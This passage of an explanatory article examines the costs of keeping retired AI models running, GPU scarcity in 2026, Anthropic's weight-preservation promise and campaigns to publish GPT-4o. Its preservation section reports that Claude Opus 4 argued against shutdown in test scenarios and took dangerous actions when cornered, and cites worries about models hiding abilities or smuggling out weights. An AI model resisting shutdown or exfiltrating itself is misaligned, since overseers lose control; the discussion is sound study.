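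The researchers describe these figures as upper bounds because they assumed there is always other work to do and ignored some limits on which GPUs can work together. The GPUs they studied also included about 3,000 assigned to services with no real traffic, which the company kept for testing and in case it had to go back to an earlier version. In a four-hour test on one server, separate from the replay, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least ten or eleven seconds for their first token.

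Little public evidence seems to exist on how long people would wait for a model they are attached to. They would probably wait longer than a business whose software fails if a reply takes more than a few seconds, especially if the delay came only at the start of a conversation and the alternative was losing the model. A developer could also run an old model only at fixed hours or let users book it in advance. If 40 people used the example server during the same hour, the hardware would cost 55 cents per person.

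### Does pooling work for very large models?

Most of the published experiments used models much smaller than the example. Aegaeon's main tests used models with 6 to 14 billion weights, and the largest model it tested had 72 billion. C2CServe's largest had 70 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't tell how closely these results apply to a retired Opus or GPT model.

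ModelLess provides the best evidence for larger models. Shi and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, spread across eight GPUs. The model released its GPUs in about one second and took about four seconds to resume, compared with more than four minutes for a cold start. The resume time fits a simple calculation for the example model, in which each of eight GPUs loads 50 GB. This would take 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 32 GB a second, and real systems rarely reach the link's full speed.

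C2CServe's method looks less suitable for a model of this size. It leaves the weights in ordinary memory and reads them over a fast link while the GPU works, so that several models can run on different slices of one chip. Luo and colleagues used it to cut cold-start delays by a factor of up to 7.1. But each token takes at least as long as reading the weights over the link. For a 400 GB model and a link of 450 GB a second, that is almost 0.9 seconds per token, which is very slow for a conversation. Eight links would cut this to 0.11 seconds. A mixture-of-experts model would also be faster, because it reads only some of its weights for each token.

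Ordinary memory can run out too. The servers in Aegaeon's tests had 2 TB each, enough for at most five 400 GB models and in practice fewer. This limit matters less to a developer with ten old models than to a cloud company with hundreds.

Pooling also can't restore the benefit of batching, because GPUs can't combine requests for different models into one batch. A single user of the example model gets 50 tokens a second from hardware that could produce 2,000. Even with no idle time, that user's tokens cost about $122 per million, 40 times as much as on a full server.

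This still leaves the total cost low if few people use the model. Suppose it gives 100 answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, and serves one user at a time. Each answer takes 20 seconds to generate, plus five seconds for waking and releasing the GPUs, so the model needs the server for about 42 minutes a day. That costs about $5,600 a year, or 15 cents an answer. If the system waits another minute after each answer in case the user replies, the annual cost rises to about $19,000. A dedicated server would cost $192,000 a year, or more than $5 an answer. The developer saves the difference only if it has other work for the GPUs, as it usually will when demand for them is high.

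### Upkeep costs beyond hardware

Some of the cost of an old model has little to do with how often people use it:

- *Porting to new chips*: when a developer replaces its GPUs, engineers have to make the old model run well on the new ones and check that its answers haven't changed.
- *Software upkeep*: serving software changes constantly, and an update written for newer models can break an older design.
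- *Security*: staff have to fix vulnerabilities and protect any server that holds the weights.
- *Safety filters*: the separate programs that screen requests and answers need testing with each model they protect.
- *Monitoring*: someone has to notice and repair a fault, even if it affects only a few users.
- *Support*: the developer has to maintain documentation and billing and answer customers' questions.

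Engineers could avoid many of the updates by freezing an old model's software in a container, a package that holds a program with everything it needs to run. But the container would still need security fixes, and it might stop working or run slowly when the GPUs changed.

Pooling reduces hardware costs but adds engineering work. Aegaeon required 5,700 lines of new code on top of existing serving software, and it has to handle differences between the models that share it. For example, the intermediate results for each token take up 128 KB in one of the models that Xiang and colleagues list and 2,560 KB in another. A developer can spread the cost of building such a system across several old models, which makes each additional one cheaper to keep.

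Developers don't publish their upkeep costs. If an engineer costs a company $400,000 a year and spends half their time on one old model, upkeep comes to $200,000, slightly more than the example model's server costs. A model that shares its design with newer ones might need only a few days' work a year. The cost also depends on how many kinds of chip the developer uses, since ten models on three kinds of chip make 30 combinations to test.

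### Is the cost really linear?

Anthropic's claim that costs rise linearly with the number of models is reasonable if every model has its own GPUs and its own upkeep. Even then, the cost of running a model depends on its size and traffic, so ten small old models could cost less than one large one. Sharing GPUs among models can make each extra model much cheaper, though the total cost may still rise linearly. Anthropic seems to accept that the cost per model can fall, because it said it was exploring the option of keeping selected models public after retirement as it reduced the cost and complexity of doing so.

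Some opponents of retirement argue that a developer can assign fewer GPUs to a model as its traffic falls, so retiring an unpopular model frees little capacity. This argument is good for a model that has gone from fifty copies to five, but weaker for the last copy, which still takes up eight GPUs in the example even if only one person uses it. Pooling gets around this minimum, but only if the developer has built a system for it or can pay another company to host the model.

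OpenAI has had about a hundred models in its API, which makes it harder to believe that a large developer could afford only a handful of old models. This doesn't disprove that costs grow linearly with the number of models, since each model might add only a modest amount. Many entries in such a catalogue are also dated versions or small variants of the same model, which can share software.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that reliable access is expensive. Each additional model adds the cost of keeping it compatible with the developer's systems and ready to answer whenever someone asks. A developer can start the model on request, which is slow, or keep a copy running, which is expensive. Mowshowitz admits that he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the cost. He still thinks developers should keep their major releases available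 for the sake of research and goodwill, if necessary at a higher price and with somewhat worse performance.

The experiments support Mowshowitz's view that an old model is cheaper to keep if users accept slower service. They also weaken his claim that providers must choose between a slow start and a permanently running copy, because a model that starts in four seconds avoids a long wait without needing its own GPUs. His argument is strongest for business customers who expect an old model to respond as quickly and reliably as it did when it was new.

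The opponents who call capacity elastic also argue that old models are cheap to keep because most of the cost is software upkeep. But if most of the cost is upkeep, cheaper inference does less to keep those models available. Suppose pooling has reduced the example model's hardware cost to $34,000 a year and upkeep costs $200,000 a year. Halving the price of GPUs would then reduce the total by only 7%.

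## If serving is cheaper, why do developers still cite a lack of capacity?

Anthropic gives one reason for retiring models on its deprecation page: "to ensure capacity for new model releases". OpenAI gave a similar reason in November 2026, after announcing that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode on 23 December, less than six months after its release. According to ASCII.jp, a Japanese technology site, OpenAI said in a follow-up post that it generally retires models two generations back as it launches new ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company as writing that this "frees up compute so more people can use our more capable models". OpenAI had said in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) in May that it was retiring older models "with limited usage" to serve newer ones better.

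In these statements, both companies say that the GPUs have a better use, not that old models have become more expensive to run. That can remain true however cheap each token becomes. GPUs were scarce for much of 2026, but a rarely used model takes up so few of them that retiring it does little to relieve a shortage.

### What the same GPUs could earn

The example server from the last section rents for about $192,000 a year. That is the hardware cost of keeping an old model available if the developer can rent another such server whenever it needs one. A developer that can't get more GPUs has to turn away some work for its newer models to keep the old one, so the opportunity cost of the server is what that work would have earned.

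This cost can rise while the cost per token falls. In the invented example below, the same server runs the developer's newest model at full load in two successive years. The price per token falls by 60%, but a more efficient model and better software raise the server's output fivefold.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per hour | 7.2 million | 36 million |
| Server rent per hour | $21.92 | $21.92 |
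| Hardware cost per million tokens | $3.04 | $0.61 |
| Price per million tokens | $8.00 | $3.20 |
| Sales per hour | $57.60 | $115.20 |

Each token costs 80% less to produce in the second year, but an hour on the server brings in twice as much. Keeping an old model on the server would therefore cost the developer about $1 million a year in lost sales. At $20 a month each, 800 subscribers could cover the server's market rent, but they would each have to pay about $105 a month to make up for the lost sales.

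The result depends on output growing by a larger factor than the price falls. If output had only doubled, the server would have earned 20% less than in the first year, and the opportunity cost would have fallen. The example also assumes that enough customers want the newer model to keep the server busy all day.

The 60% price cut is close to a real figure. In November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). She also said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. They would have had little reason to agree if cheaper tokens had made an hour on those chips less valuable. But Nvidia benefits when investors believe its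 chips hold their value, and "up to twice" gives only the largest increase.

Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same job. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol was 54% more token-efficient on multi-step coding tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If he meant 54% more work per token, the same job takes about 35% fewer tokens. Moving programmers from an older model to Sol would then have freed GPUs, and OpenAI could now free more by moving them off Sol if its successor is even more efficient.

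The GPUs could also train new models, but a single freed server adds little, because training a large model takes thousands of GPUs joined by fast links. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents GPUs to other AI developers, said in November that rents were rising for large clusters suited to training and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). The realistic alternative use for a few servers that hold an old model is usually serving a newer one.

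The hardware cost of keeping the old model therefore depends heavily on the developer's position:

| Developer's position | What the old model costs it | Example server, per year |
|---|---|---|
| It can't get more GPUs | Lost sales of a newer model | About $1 million |
| It can rent more GPUs | Market rent | $192,000 |
| It has GPUs that it can't use, return or rent out | Electricity | About $9,000 |

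The first amount comes from the invented second year, and the last is based on an assumed server power draw of 10 kilowatts and an assumed electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff costs are extra in every case.

### GPUs were scarce for much of 2026

*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that rents for H100 and B200 GPUs fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, then began to recover in April and May. On a different index, reported in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), the hourly rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by early August. Rent for the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

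Rents rose even though Nvidia was selling far more hardware. Observer reports that the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October was 110% higher than a year earlier. Higher prices probably account for some of the increase.

AI developers also behaved as if they were short of GPUs. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reports that OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, to move computing power to its core services. In April, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were reaching their usage caps sooner than expected, and Anthropic called the shortage a top priority. Even paying ChatGPT subscribers had limits on the newest models. According to OpenAI's March release notes, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model when they reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

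Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's computing power through 2029. A company that expected to have plenty of spare GPUs would be unlikely to make that commitment.

Manufacturers can't quickly end the shortage, partly because AI servers also need large amounts of specialised memory. The research firm TrendForce expects memory supplies to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Nvidia's list price for one GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, has risen from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told a data-centre conference in April that electricity supply and grid connections are also limits.

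### Did demand grow faster than efficiency?

Token counts give only a rough answer. Broadband Breakfast reported demand of about 6 million tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in March 2026. The first figure is almost certainly a misprint for 6 billion, since demand would otherwise have grown 2,500-fold in five months. If it was 6 billion, demand grew 2.5-fold, an annual rate of about ninefold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given capability falls at a similar rate, five- to tenfold a year, but their figure doesn't measure how many tokens a GPU can produce.

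GPU rents are better evidence. They rose from spring to autumn, which suggests that demand was growing faster than efficiency. If GPU productivity had grown faster than demand for tokens, customers would have needed fewer GPU-hours, and because the supply of GPUs was also growing, rents should have fallen. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the extra demand came from training and from companies that rented GPUs before they needed them.

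聯合新聞網 offers the Jevons paradox as an explanation. When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may find so many new uses for it that total consumption rises. Galabov made a similar point about AI agents, which call a model many times to finish one task. He argued that more efficient models had not reduced the need for computing.

The picture was less clear by December, when 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* relayed a TechCrunch report that AI spending had stalled, partly because usage was not growing as fast as token prices were falling. If that continues, efficiency could catch up with demand.

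Developers also choose how to use any capacity they gain. In August, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that it was giving free users unlimited text chats with one of its newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna. It could surely have spared a few servers for an old model too, but it preferred to give more people access to newer ones, which is also how it justified the November retirement. OpenAI's lack of capacity is real, but it results partly from the company's priorities.

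### How much hardware does a retirement free?

OpenAI's explanation in May has an obvious weakness, because retiring a model that few people use frees little capacity. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users were still using GPT-4o before its removal. If they needed about as much computing as other users, the model took up about 0.1% of the capacity serving ChatGPT. OpenAI would have gained even less, because most of those users presumably switched to another of its models.

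Anthropic lists twenty model versions that it has retired from its API since November 2024. Running six copies of each, with eight GPUs per copy, would take 960 GPUs. Broadband Breakfast reported in April that xAI, Musk's AI company, was expanding to 555,000 GPUs. The twenty models would use less than 0.2% of a fleet that size.

Even if a developer kept every model, these small amounts of hardware would add up slowly. In early December 2026 Anthropic listed sixteen active models, fifteen of which it had released that year. Keeping fifteen more models a year, at six copies each, would add only 720 GPUs annually. But a company that never retired a model would soon have dozens to maintain, so the growing list better supports a claim that engineers' time is short than a claim that hardware is.

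The capacity argument is stronger for models that still have many users. A developer keeps spare servers for each model's busy periods, and it needs fewer when one model serves everyone. Suppose four models each need 100 servers on average and another 40 in reserve, or 560 in total. If their busy periods are independent, a single model serving all the users needs a reserve of about 40 × √4 = 80 servers instead of 160. Retiring three of the models would free 80 servers, about 14% of the total.

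The actual saving would be smaller, because many people use AI during the same working hours. A developer could also get much of that saving without retiring any models, by using model pooling to move GPUs between models as demand changes.

Some opponents of retirement say that when Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2025, the model was still used more than many newer ones on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's own capacity the model used. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and Asianet Newsable reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which uses OpenRouter's data, warns that the data give a partial view of demand.

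Retiring the model could have freed capacity even though it was bringing in revenue, which these opponents cite as evidence that retirement saved nothing. If its customers moved to a newer Sonnet at a similar price, Anthropic kept most of the revenue, and the saving depends on how many GPU servers the newer model needed for the same work. Suppose the old model used 100 servers. If the newer one needs 60, retirement frees 40, but if it reasons at length and needs 120, retirement makes the shortage worse. Anthropic doesn't publish these figures, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

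### Could old models run on old chips?

A developer could run its old models on GPUs it no longer wants for its newest ones, and such chips stay useful for a long time. Nvidia's V100 is nearly ten years old and can still run some medium-sized language models, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*. The V100 is poorly suited to the 400 GB example model, whose weights alone would need thirteen of the 32 GB cards.

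Old chips are still in demand. Kress described price increases for Hopper rentals, so a developer with unwanted H100s may be able to rent them out or run smaller new models on them. Using them to serve an old model is nearly free only if nobody else will pay much for them.

Electricity can also be the scarce resource. If a data centre already uses all the power it can get, a 10-kilowatt server that holds an old model takes the place of 10 kilowatts of newer chips, which might produce several times as many tokens. The opportunity cost can then be high even if the old chips have no resale value.

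A large developer may soon have older GPUs it doesn't want, according to one unconfirmed report. Sen writes that the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which are Hopper chips with more memory than the H100. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants at about $5 an hour each. The 960 GPUs for Anthropic's twenty retired models would be about 2% of that cluster and cost $42 million a year at that rate. That is about 0.1% of the roughly $37 billion a year ($3.1 billion a month) that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX once all its capacity is ready.

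Musk disputes the wider suggestion that Anthropic is leaving. He says Anthropic told him it would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wanted much more capacity. Giving up the H200s wouldn't prove that Anthropic has GPUs to spare, because a developer short of capacity may still drop older chips if newer ones give it more tokens for the same money. But Anthropic would then struggle to argue that it couldn't find hardware for old models, since it would be handing back fifty times as many GPUs as those models need.

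### Signs that the shortage is easing

In late November, sellers began struggling to find buyers for some GPUs, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which draws on that report, quotes an executive at a company that sells inference as saying that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. The article also reports that at one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and only 23% wanted to buy.

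SpaceX also cut its asking price for small groups of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX is bringing small customers' prices closer to those that Anthropic and Google already pay, and don't regard the cut as a collapse. CafeF also links the extra supply to new American export restrictions, which have left some data centres in Asia with capacity they can't use as planned.

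The price indices moved much less. The on-demand price of a B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows that it recovered to $9.52 an hour in the week to 28 November. H100 and H200 prices also rose that week. These indices rely mainly on smaller, specialised cloud companies, so they may not reflect conditions at the largest ones.

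Keeping old models available could become cheaper before the wider shortage ends. A rarely used model needs only a few servers, and if Musk is right, small groups of GPUs are already getting cheaper to rent while large training clusters get more expensive.

Forecasts for 2027 conflict. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the world has built far too little computing infrastructure, though OpenAI depends on investors who share that view. CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, expects GPU rental prices in India to rise by 15% to 20% over the next 12 to 18 months unless memory supplies improve or other chip designs are widely adopted. But SpaceX plans to add about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, roughly three or four times what it expects to have at the end of 2026. If SpaceX and its rivals build as much as they plan, rental prices could fall.

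A Goldman Sachs trading desk expects a temporary gap in data-centre orders in 2027, according to an article that Freedom Bunker reposted as *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). Weak demand would lower GPU rents at first, but fewer orders would also mean less new hardware later.

A lasting GPU surplus would test the two companies' explanations for retiring models. Anthropic says it currently retires models because of limited capacity and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but it hasn't said how much spare capacity it would need. If GPU rents fell for a year and Anthropic kept retiring models at the same pace, a GPU shortage would no longer be a convincing reason. OpenAI removes models from ChatGPT based on their generation, so it would keep doing so even when GPUs were plentiful, unless it changed that rule.

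## What does preserving a retired model's weights secure?

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models, so it could make a retired one available again. Storing the weights costs very little, but returning a model to service would take engineers and GPUs, which the promise doesn't cover.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of every model it deploys for "significant internal use" after making the promise, for at least as long as the company exists. It didn't define "significant", so outsiders can't tell which unreleased models it will keep.

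Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development, use and deployment when deprecating it. Staff are to record every answer and take particular care to draw out any preferences about future models. Anthropic keeps the transcripts and its own analysis with the weights, as part of a post-deployment report.

In a trial, Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 about its retirement before retiring it. The model's answers were generally neutral but included requests to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued a particular model's character. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview procedure and published a trial support page for people moving between models.

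Anthropic's four reasons are the downsides of retirement mentioned earlier: the loss to users, the loss to researchers, possible harm to the models, and a safety risk. The safety reason comes from fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, especially if its replacement didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no other option, it did things its developers consider dangerous.

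Anthropic set no date or condition for returning a stored model to service. It did not promise to act on the preferences that models express or to publish the interview reports. It was considering keeping selected models available to the public and giving past models "some concrete means of pursuing their interests".

### Has any other developer promised the same?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have done so. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, an independent developer asked whether the company keeps or deletes the weights of a model like GPT-4o after retirement. The developer wasn't asking for continued access. In July 2026, campaigners for GPT-4o asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete it. The company had not responded by October, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*.

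Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. This is one observer's impression from a year ago, so it can't rule out a similar promise from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Meta and xAI have published the weights of some older models, which protects those models better than a promise would because anyone can keep a copy. Publication doesn't protect the models they haven't released this way.

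A developer may well keep old weights without promising to. Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic was already keeping its weights before it promised to. The public promise mainly makes it more embarrassing for the company to stop.

### Storing a model costs about $9 a month

Cloud companies charge very little to store an unused file. At an assumed price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, typical of ordinary cloud storage, the 400 GB example model costs 400 × $0.023 = $9.20 a month to store, or about $110 a year. A server to run the model costs about $110 every five hours.

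A careful developer would keep several copies in different places. Storing three copies of each of the twenty model versions that Anthropic has retired from its API would cost about $6,600 a year if each were the size of the example. If each were ten times larger, storage would cost $66,000 a year, about a third of the annual cost of running one example server.

*Model weight preservation*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, gives a similar figure. Its author asked three chatbots what it would cost to store one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each estimated less than $100 a year. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic hasn't published the model's size. But even at ten times the estimate, storage would be a trivial expense for a large company. Guarding the copies against theft may cost more than storing them.

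At these prices, a developer has little reason to keep only one version of each model. One name may cover several sets of weights, and users can care greatly about which one they get. According to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, fans of GPT-4o preferred GPT-4o-latest, a text-only version they found more communicative than the one OpenAI kept in its API. OpenAI could therefore store a version of GPT-4o without preserving the one these users miss.

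### Bringing a model back costs far more

Weights are only part of a working service. To bring a model back, a developer would have to:

1. Find the other files the weights depend on, including the code for the model's design and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With the wrong tokenizer, the model would produce nonsense.
2. Catch up on the porting, software updates and safety-filter tests that the model missed while it was in storage.
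3. Reconnect the tools that users expect, such as web search, voice and memory of earlier conversations.
4. Compare its answers with saved ones from before its retirement, to check that it still behaves in the same way.

In its preservation commitment, Anthropic mentions only the weights. It presumably keeps the model's code too, because it describes the commitment as a way to make past models available again.

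If this work takes two engineers three months, at $400,000 a year each, their time costs $200,000. That would pay to store one copy of the example model for 1,800 years. The developer would also have to pay for the GPUs and the upkeep.

The work probably gets harder with time, as the engineers who know the model leave and the chips it ran on go out of use. A developer could limit this by storing the serving software with the weights and restarting each old model once a year. A four-hour test on the example server would cost about $90, plus staff time. Anthropic hasn't said whether it does anything like this.

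### Should a developer keep a dangerous model?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that Anthropic's four reasons make a considerable case, but he thinks the company shouldn't have promised to preserve weights. Safety tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, partly because a capable model might hide them, and people have often discovered new abilities months after a release. In his example, Anthropic finds out that a model already in use can help build biological weapons and has to shut it down quickly. If the company kept the weights, an outsider could steal them, or an AI system could smuggle them out.

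Häggström also rejects Anthropic's safety reason. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise react dangerously, the company should never have built that AI.

*Model weight preservation* finds the worry about theft fairly compelling. One of its readers suggested storing a retired model on machines with no network connection, where safety researchers could study it, and deleting it on a set date. An unbreakable promise to preserve weights might help people make deals with AI systems that don't share their goals, but *Model weight preservation* doubts that anyone would believe it and considers a promise with safety exceptions more credible.

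Anthropic could add such an exception without losing much, because Häggström's argument hardly applies to the old models that users want back. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, as competitive with the best American models. A criminal who can get Kimi K3 for free would gain little by stealing Claude Opus 3. Häggström's argument is stronger for Anthropic's newest models, which the published promise covers without exception.

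### Does preservation help the model itself?

*Model weight preservation* welcomes Anthropic's promise to preserve weights as a precedent, because it gets a company into the habit of taking the possible interests of AI systems seriously and avoiding irreversible steps. The paper expresses much less confidence that storing the weights would directly benefit a model that had interests.

Preserving a retired model's weights may not secure its survival. Suppose that after your death, scientists used your stored DNA to create people with exactly your genes, who went on to live happy lives. You wouldn't have survived as one of them. Unlike DNA, weights encode most of a model's psychology, but the author thinks the comparison still holds. If someone with both your genes and your psychology lived in a distant galaxy, that person's survival wouldn't be yours either.

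If anything in an AI system has interests, it might be a copy running on particular hardware, or a single conversation. Storing the weights elsewhere doesn't keep either going. A developer could try to preserve every machine that had run the model, but chatbots estimated that this would cost between a million and 100 million times as much as storing one copy of the weights.

Anthropic's safety reason has the same problem. The company hopes that a model will be less likely to resist shutdown if it expects to be preserved, but this works only if the model sees preservation as survival. A capable model might reach the essay's conclusion and consider the archive irrelevant.

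The author suggests that interviewers explain these arguments to a model before asking what it wants. In the author's conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported they would prefer modified weights to exact preservation. Such answers may depend heavily on the wording of the question, and Anthropic hasn't promised to act on them.

Preserving the weights has practical benefits regardless of these philosophical questions. Researchers need the exact weights to compare an old model with a new one, and users need them to talk to the old model again.

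### A promise that lasts as long as the company

Some opponents of retirement object that the developer may never bring a preserved model back, and that for its users, a model stored forever might as well not exist. They also argue that a later return couldn't restore everything, because by then people would have moved on and the communities around the model would have broken up.

Storing a retired model's weights is a poor substitute for keeping the model available, but it preserves the option of offering the model again, which could become more valuable as serving gets cheaper. If a model is too expensive to run in 2026 but cheap to run in 2032, the developer can restore access only if it kept the weights.

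The choice also depends on the company's survival. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve its models lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests that Anthropic commit to having someone else take over the weights if it fails, at least until the weights are safe to publish.

A buyer of the whole company would inherit Anthropic's public promise, but users might have no way to enforce it, since Anthropic made it in a blog post and not in a contract with them. A buyer of the weights alone might have no obligation to keep them. In an insolvency, the people winding up the company would have to raise money for its creditors. They could probably sell the newest weights, but the oldest might be worth nothing to a buyer and would be kept only if someone chose to pay for their storage.

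Software companies already handle this problem with escrow. The developer deposits a copy of its code with an independent firm, under a contract that specifies who gets it if the developer goes out of business. An escrow agreement for old weights would cost little compared with serving them, but Anthropic's commitments don't include one.

### Who else could run an old model?

A developer that doesn't want to serve an old model could let someone else do it. Users can also build imitations, which don't require the weights.

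| Arrangement | Who pays | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Whoever runs the model | Trade secrets, safety, and the fact that the developer can't undo it |
| An independent foundation | Donors, governments or users | Steady funding, security and the developer's consent |
| Dedicated machines at a cloud company | The customer | A high minimum price and the developer's consent |
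| Users' own imitations | The user | The result is a different model |

### The campaign to publish GPT-4o

In *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from 2 February 2026, users asked OpenAI to release the model's weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence. ITHome counted 472 signatures in October, compared with 23,930 on a petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API. The larger petition had a ten-month head start, but the gap suggests that most supporters wanted OpenAI to keep running the model rather than have to run it themselves.

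In *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models by Open-Sourcing GPT-4o and GPT-5.1*, Linda Foster asks for the final checkpoints (the finished weights) of both models. Checkpoints from earlier in training wouldn't have the manner that users came to like.

In late July 2026, the opensource4o coalition, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and change the model, even commercially. If OpenAI wasn't ready to decide, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete the weights.

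On 7 October a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models, under which it would publish the finished GPT-4o but keep its training data, training methods and internal tools to itself. BlueBeba compared this to sharing a dish without the recipe, and complained that OpenAI considers the model outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away forever.

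OpenAI could reasonably believe that GPT-4o earns too little to be worth serving and that its weights would still help competitors, because they would reveal the model's size and design, which OpenAI has not published. According to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025), the company kept its most valuable intellectual property secret when it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. GPT-4o's secrets are probably worth less each year as newer published models overtake it. If OpenAI still wanted to protect the way the model handles speech and images, it could publish only a text version, which is what many fans want anyway.

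The safety argument is harder to settle. The coalition points out that OpenAI's system card of August 2024, a safety report on GPT-4o, rated the model low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. OpenAI's summary confirms that three of the four categories scored low, but the fourth, persuasion, scored "borderline medium". Persuasion is the category closest to the main complaint against GPT-4o, that it seriously harmed vulnerable users, as lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026). The ratings also predate the version the coalition wants by seven months, so they don't directly describe those weights.

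OpenAI would also have to consider what other people might do with the model. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI has named hostile fine-tuning as a particular risk of open models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to release open source reasoning LLM without usage restrictions*. Outsiders could use it to remove a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that businesses may need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. ITHome reports that from September 2025, one of those protections passed some emotional or sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Someone running a published copy of GPT-4o could leave that protection out, and many fans probably would, because they disliked it. OpenAI can change or withdraw a service that turns out to be harmful, but it can't recall weights that people have already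 downloaded.

People at OpenAI have disagreed about open weights. In February 2025 Altman wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone there shared his view and the issue wasn't the highest priority (Willison, 2025). Dellinger reports that in July 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". Ball added that he might still accept open models with Kimi K3's level of risk. GPT-4o is far less capable than Kimi K3, so concern about dangerous abilities alone wouldn't seem to justify withholding it, though its effect on vulnerable users is a separate question.

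Open weights have powerful supporters. An industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares them to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. AskFuzz's *Microsoft, Nvidia urge US support for open AI models* reports that 25 companies and organisations signed the letter, including Nvidia and Meta. But the signatories are asking American policymakers not to restrict open models, which helps GPT-4o's fans only if OpenAI publishes its weights.

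Campaigners often cite xAI as a precedent. According to the petition *Open Source GPT-4o*, xAI published Grok-1, a model with 314 billion weights, in March 2024, and Grok-2.5 in August 2025. The organisers correctly conclude that no technical obstacle prevents OpenAI from doing the same. xAI's example also shows that a commercial developer can give away superseded models and keep selling new ones, but it doesn't address OpenAI's concerns about GPT-4o.

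Publishing GPT-4o's weights would end OpenAI's costs of keeping the model available, but users would then need GPUs. If GPT-4o is the size of the example model, a server for it rents for about $16,000 a month, or about $34 each if the 472 people who signed *Save GPT-4o* shared it. Hosting companies would probably charge for the model by the token and compete on price, as they did with Llama 2, so most users would not need to rent a server.

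### A foundation for old models

A foundation could run retired models without publishing their weights. Some opponents of retirement have offered to help set one up. The petition *Preserve GPT-4o as Global AI Heritage* calls on OpenAI, governments and the public to create a "Global AI Legacy Fund" that would keep the model available for education and research.

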